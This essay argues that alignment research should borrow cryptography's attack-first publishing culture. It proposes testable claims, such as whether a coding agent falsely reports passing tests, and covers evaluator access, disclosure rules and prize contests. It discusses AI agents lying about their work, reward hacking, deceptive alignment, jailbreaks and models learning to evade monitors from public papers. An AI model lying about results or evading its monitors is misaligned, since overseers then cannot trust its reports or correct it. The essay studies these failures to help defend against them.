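Some people would like alignment research to work more like ePrint, which has no rule like the Alignment Journal's against attacks without theory. Researchers would post safety proposals early, in a form that others can attack, and the attacks would earn as much credit as the proposals. Bad ideas should then fail sooner, and in public. The argument needs five premises:

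- Researchers can state a safety proposal precisely enough for it to fail.
- Outsiders can get hold of whatever they need to test.
- Other people can check a claimed break cheaply.
- Breaking a proposal brings some reward.
- Publishing breaks does more good than harm.

For schemes posted on ePrint, all five are roughly true. In alignment each is true of some work and false of the rest.

### The "security mindset" debate

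Comparisons between AI safety and security often start from Bruce Schneier's observation that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* applies this to machines smarter than their designers, which may pursue an objective in ways nobody foresaw. It argues that preparing for this strains a designer much as an intelligent opponent strains a cryptographer.

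Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote two fictional dialogues about the security mindset. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional tries to persuade a philanthropist that secure software needs special attention. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the philanthropist asks about a system so new that its builders would have to invent their own best practices, and is told that this is "serious business". *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes a later example from Yudkowsky about passwords. A careful programmer encrypts the password file even though no outsider should be able to open it. A programmer with the security mindset stores only a hash of each password, with random data mixed in, so that even someone who decrypts the file doesn't get the passwords.

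The same post quotes Paul Christiano as saying that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and that the reverse is also true. One of his reasons is that if an advanced AI could fail badly by itself, an attacker will probably cause that failure on purpose first. *Security Mindset*, by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, adds that a system won't have a security feature unless somebody designs it in. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* predicts that exploitable models will defeat many alignment proposals. The danger is clearest when one model supervises another, because training may push the supervised model towards whatever fools its supervisor.

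The AI researcher Quintin Pope (not the Giacomo Pope who translated the SIKE attack) rejected the comparison with security in 2023. He argued that security is hard because attackers adapt, so a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none. In his view, training doesn't adapt in this way, so a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time won't become less reliable with use, and he considers such a method very close to a full solution. A reader replied that even if the training process is neutral, the AI it produces may not be, so whoever chooses the objective and the data still has to ask how those choices could go wrong. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he wants research to concentrate on not creating one.

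Even without an adversary, if each training run has a 99% chance of success and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in twenty runs is 18%. Pope suggests training several models and having them check each other, which works if they fail for different reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same issue of shared failures for the whole field, which increasingly relies on combining several imperfect techniques. If three techniques each fail one time in ten, all three fail together once in a thousand cases when their failures are independent, but this could rise to once in ten if they share a weakness. Outside attackers could help find out whether the techniques share a weakness, as long as they attack the whole combination and not just each technique separately.

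The case for attack-first publishing doesn't depend on whether an AI resembles an attacker, although most of this debate is about that question. Designers overlook flaws even when nothing is trying to exploit them. Step 9 of Chen's lattice algorithm contained an accidental bug, and it took readers looking for mistakes to find it.

Pope also objects that people can learn security by breaking things because they can tell when they have broken something, while in alignment they mostly can't. I find this objection much harder to answer. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed a way to align a superintelligent AI, which Pope sums up as rewarding it for making people smile. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but Yudkowsky's reply depends on beliefs about what rewards do to a powerful AI, and nobody has tested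 those either.

His other example is the "optimization demon", a self-reinforcing pattern that exploits flaws in a search process and takes it over. A forum user built a small case in which gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, produced one. About two and a half years later, someone raised the number of dimensions in the experiment from 16 to 1,000 and got very different results. People disagreed about what either experiment meant for real networks, and nobody had said in advance what evidence would settle the question.

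### Rewriting a vague claim so that it can fail

Nicholas Carlini, who has broken more AI defences than almost anyone, warned alignment researchers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that their goals are harder to define than those of image defences. An image defence has to give the picture its correct label. Alignment researchers may want a model never to explain how to build a bomb, but Carlini doesn't know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 exactly when a model has given that explanation. He expects papers that claim robustness without defining it.

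But designers can make a single refutable claim without defining harm or honesty in general. Suppose a company announces that its honesty training stops coding agents from lying about their work. No result could refute this, because the company can always call a lie a mistake, or blame an unusual task or an old version of the model. Outsiders could attack the invented version below.

| Part of the claim | What the designers commit to |
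|---|---|
| Model | One set of published weights with fixed instructions, which include an order to report test results truthfully |
| Threat | The attacker picks a group of tasks from a public pool of 50,000, a time limit and a number of attempts, but can't write anything that the model reads |
| Metric | The share of runs in which the agent reports that all tests passed although its own last test run showed a failure |
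| Threshold | At most 1%, whatever conditions the attacker picks |
| Refutation | The attacker names the conditions, an independent program does 1,000 new runs under them, and 25 or more end in a false report |

A short program can compare the agent's report with the test log, so nobody has to guess what the model intended, and an attacker has no judge model to fool. The limit of 25 allows for chance variation. If the true rate is 1%, about ten false reports are likely, and the chance of 25 or more is below one in 20,000. Even after a hundred separate attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds by luck is still under half a percent. If the true rate is 4%, the count would reach 25 about 99 times in 100. If a run costs 50 cents, checking a claimed break costs $500.

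The ban on writing to the model follows Carlini's advice to avoid any problem that includes adversarial examples as a special case, because "you're going to lose". If attackers could write whatever they liked, they would be testing the model's resistance to jailbreaks. The ban makes them look instead for circumstances in which the model stops being honest, such as an impossible task with one attempt left.

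The claim still has no equivalent of a security level. The designers could add that finding such circumstances takes at least 20,000 runs, but then somebody has to count the attacker's runs, which only works if everyone uses the same server. The claim is also very narrow. An agent that passes may lie about other things, and the designers could have trained it on the 50,000 tasks. At least the narrowness is visible, and anyone can propose a wider claim to the company, though I suspect many companies would decline.

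### Getting access to the system

Anyone could download everything needed to attack HAWK, but someone who wants to attack a company's alignment method may have only a chat window. That is enough to find jailbreaks, but not to test a claim about a model's activations or what training changed. Outsiders can often try a published method on a model with public weights, but if they break it there, the company can say its own model is different.

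In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the move (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and talk to staff (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). At the end of that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)).

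These evaluators could test things that nobody outside can, but the companies still have considerable control over what they see, which risks they investigate and what the public hears. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly. The two firms were already business partners, and Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab they assess. Beullens, by contrast, didn't need the Rainbow team's permission to attack their scheme, and the team didn't pay him.

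Evaluators also need information from employees. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees around the start of October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

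A law could make access depend less on companies' goodwill. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants compulsory testing by qualified third parties for four kinds of risk, and an agency that can block a model, as the US aviation regulator can with aircraft. Only approved testers would get access under that plan. A company could best support a culture like ePrint's by promising that evaluators may publish a failure without its consent. By early October the rules on access, reporting and funding were unsettled.

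### Models that don't exist yet

Castryck and Decru attacked the version of SIKE that NIST was considering, but alignment proposals are often meant for models that nobody has built. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but its author expects the problem to get substantially harder. If it does, a method could survive every attack on today's models and still fail on the models it was designed for.

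Even results for existing models don't carry over well to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. Results also go out of date. When Anthropic and OpenAI published their tests of each other's models in August 2025, both had already released newer ones, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Each company said its new model had improved, but the other had not tested that model.

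Christiano is more hopeful. He thinks researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it becomes dangerous. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. If deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training only so that it can misbehave later, turns out to be a problem at all, he gives better than even odds that the same is true of it.

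A successful attack on a small model can also be evidence about larger ones if it exposes a flaw in the reasoning behind a method. For example, the theorem against contrast-consistent search doesn't depend on model size. But if a debate between two AI systems fails because both are too weak to argue well, the failure is little evidence about stronger systems. Designers could prevent some disputes by stating beforehand which failures on today's models they would accept as evidence against their method.

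### Checking breaks and rewarding them

A defence can be checked very quickly when the goal is clear. Carlini describes a recent image defence from a leading security conference that classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. Its designers' own attack should have caused more errors, but it raised accuracy to 100% on a sample. Carlini reasoned that reversing the attack's direction should lower accuracy. He changed one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. He says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, but he doesn't think anyone can do this for a language model. Language models may be easier to defend, because text gives an attacker fewer options than images do, but he couldn't tell if somebody had succeeded.

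An attack-first culture for alignment should probably start with claims that a program can check, like the one about test reports, even though they cover only part of what matters. Easy checks also protect designers from overstated attacks. Security researchers get attention for announcing flaws, including some that nobody could ever exploit, so some of their colleagues insist on a working demonstration. An alignment attack could similarly come with code that reproduces the failure on fresh runs. Thought experiments like those in ARC's contest can be valuable but wouldn't meet that standard, so readers should be able to tell which kind of criticism they are reading.

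Of the conditions an attack-first culture needs, rewards for attackers are the easiest to provide with money. Machine learning conferences already give prizes to attack papers, and AI systems are making attacks less work. But alignment is a small field, and the people whose proposal you break may later review your grant application or decide whether to hire you. Cryptographers face this risk too, though they can look for jobs at more universities.

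Carlini's own field also suggests that public attacks don't guarantee good defences. Over a decade of such attacks, researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples and, by his account, made very limited progress on one small problem. The best results seemed to be rising steadily in 2020, then levelled off over the next four years. He thinks the problem may have been too hard because researchers assumed an attacker who knows everything about the model and can change any pixel.

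Attacks on NIST's candidates were useful partly because some of the 69 submissions seem to be sound, which left NIST something to choose. If every current alignment proposal is badly flawed, more attackers will only show this sooner. Anyone about to rely on one would still benefit from knowing, but they wouldn't have anything better to use.

### When the proposal is already in use

Cryptographers publish attacks on proposals immediately, but they warn the maker when an attack affects a product. An AI company can announce a safety method and start using it in a product on the same day, so a paper that refutes the method may also show readers how to misuse the product. The company may be able to block a known attack with a filter within hours, but removing the underlying weakness could take another round of training. If the weights are public, people will keep using old copies that nobody can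 fix.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) treats attacks on AI models as both a legal and a technical question. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* suggests that AI companies could pay users to report severe flaws privately. This would protect other users, but it would also let a company hide evidence that its method doesn't work.

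A better rule might depend on what a stranger could do with the attack, regardless of whether the company calls its method a proposal. Somebody who finds that a coding agent lies when it has one attempt left should publish immediately, because users can protect themselves and criminals gain almost nothing. Somebody who finds a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon could wait for a short, fixed period before reporting how often it works and what kind of method it uses, and give the exact text only to the company and an independent group that can confirm it. Google's withheld quantum circuits show the limits of this approach, since an announcement can help others work out the withheld details.

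Alignment has a further difficulty that cryptography lacks. Publishing an attack on a cipher doesn't change the cipher, but companies train language models on public text, so a paper on how to evade a monitor could end up in the training data of a model that the monitor is supposed to watch. Nobody knows how much this matters. Authors could ask companies to leave such papers out of training data, or block crawlers as ePrint does, but neither is reliable.

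### Five measures and how they might fail

A lightly screened archive would need little staff time. Arb Research's list for 2025 averages about two items a day, a fifth of what ePrint handles. One part-time editor could probably manage that, at least until machine-written papers raised the volume. The archive would more likely fail because nobody used it, since authors already post on arXiv and the Alignment Forum. An index might do more good. It would give each proposal a permanent number and a page linking to every attack and reply, wherever they appeared. Somebody would have to maintain these pages for years, even for dull proposals.

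*The Alignment Problem* suggests "alignment scheme-breaking contests". Based on what Microsoft and ARC paid out, a standing set of challenges might cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Some entrants would win by exploiting a bug in the checking program, which deserves a smaller prize. It would be worse if nobody tried to win a prize and the designers then cited the unclaimed prize as evidence of safety, so organisers should publish how many people entered and what they attempted.

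Open test models would help give attackers access. Designers could release a small model trained with their method and an otherwise identical one trained without it, so that attackers can see what the method contributed. Besides training the models, designers would mainly need an engineer's time to keep them usable. HAWK-256 played a similar role for HAWK, but cryptographers have a good idea of how much more work it takes to attack the full version of a scheme than a small one. Nobody has an equally reliable rule for safety methods, so what attackers learn from a small model might not apply to larger ones. Releasing several sizes would at least show how the results change with size.

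A journal could publish attack notes of three or four pages that state the claim being attacked, supply the code and include the designers' reply. If a reviewer needs half a day to rerun each attack, 200 notes a year would take 100 working days. The obvious risk is that the journal would fill with easy attacks on weak papers that nobody uses. Carlini has heard the complaint that you can always find a bad paper to attack. The journal could give priority to attacks on methods that companies use or other researchers build on. It should also accept failed attacks, like the ones on SIDH that Martindale and Panny described.

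Disclosure rules are harder to run than to write, because somebody has to receive the reports, confirm them and deal with the companies' lawyers. Companies will ask for extensions, especially if a real fix requires a new model. A fixed deadline for publishing the failure rate would limit the delay, even if the exact attack stays private for longer. The rules also need to protect researchers who comply with them against injunctions like Volkswagen's. They would do little for models with public weights, because thousands of people may be running copies and there is no complete list of whom to warn.
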